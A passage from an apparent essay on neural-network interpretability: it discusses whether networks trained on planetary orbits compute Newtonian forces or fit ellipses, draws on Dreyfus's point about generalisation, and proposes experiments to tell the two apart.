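where $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1, in units where $G$ times the star's mass is 1, and the time step is 0.2. Its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity it would move on to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is 1 towards the star, which subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct point on the circle.

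A network that sees a hundred positions has another option. It can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes suggested that the networks did something like this:

| Positions the network sees | Variance in force explained | Variance in ellipse measurements explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The networks that saw more positions also predicted orbits better. Kepler's description can therefore be more useful to a network for prediction, and a network's failure to apply Newton's law doesn't show that it lacks any theory of orbits. These probes again measure only whether a quantity is present in the network, and both kinds of quantity could be read fairly easily from both networks. Liu and colleagues did not edit the encoded ellipse to see whether the predicted path changed.

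*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, November 2026) showed why the difference between the presence of a feature and its use matters for forecasting. Orbit models were trained to estimate physical quantities as well as positions. Learning to estimate angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved a model's long forecasts, even though the model didn't use the estimates to make those forecasts. But better estimates of a physical quantity did not always improve long forecasts. In separate experiments with models given images of a pendulum, the typical error in the forecast angle was 0.22 radians for a model that used learned equations of motion and 0.88 radians for one that predicted image features.

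### A different theory or none

Dreyfus had warned against reading too much into failures of this kind. He wrote in 1992 that when a network gives an unexpected answer, we could say that it has failed to generalise, but we could "equally well" say that it has been using a different definition of what counts as the same type of case, and that the difference has only now become apparent. In the story of the tanks, for example, the network had learned to detect shadows, and it generalised well to other pictures with shadows.

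This objection applies to the search for a force law, because the program could use only $m_1$, $m_2$ and $r$. If the network's answers depended on something else, such as the lengths of an ellipse's axes, the best formula in those three quantities would probably look like nonsense and change from sample to sample. The five different formulas are good evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, but not good evidence that it used no consistent rule.

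Taken too far, though, Dreyfus's warning would mean that no network could ever count as failing to generalize, because any set of answers fits some definition of "the same type". Similarly, any unit detects some feature if we can invent a name for it. Anyone who claims that a network has a different theory therefore has to state the theory and use it to predict further answers, preferably further mistakes.

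Suppose a version of NETtalk has not been trained on "have", "give", "love", "come" and "done", and gets all five vowels wrong. If it has learned that a final *e* lengthens the vowel before it, every mistake should be the long sound of the written vowel. If it has no rule for these words, the mistakes should vary. With four equally likely wrong vowels for each word, all five mistakes would be the long sound only once in 1,024 tries. Vafa and colleagues used the same logic in their study of Othello to predict which boards the networks would confuse.

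An experiment on orbits could distinguish whether a network computes forces, fits an ellipse, or has no consistent theory. The experimenter would let a simulated planet follow one ellipse for 80 steps, give it a sudden push, and show the network ten steps of the new orbit before having it predict the next position. A network that computes forces from the latest positions should follow the new orbit at once. One that fits a single ellipse to all the positions in its input should make errors in the direction of the old orbit, and these should shrink as the input includes more of the new orbit. If the network has no consistent theory, neither account should predict its errors on fresh orbits. The experimenter could then edit the network's encoding of the ellipse's length and check whether the predicted path grows or shrinks to match.
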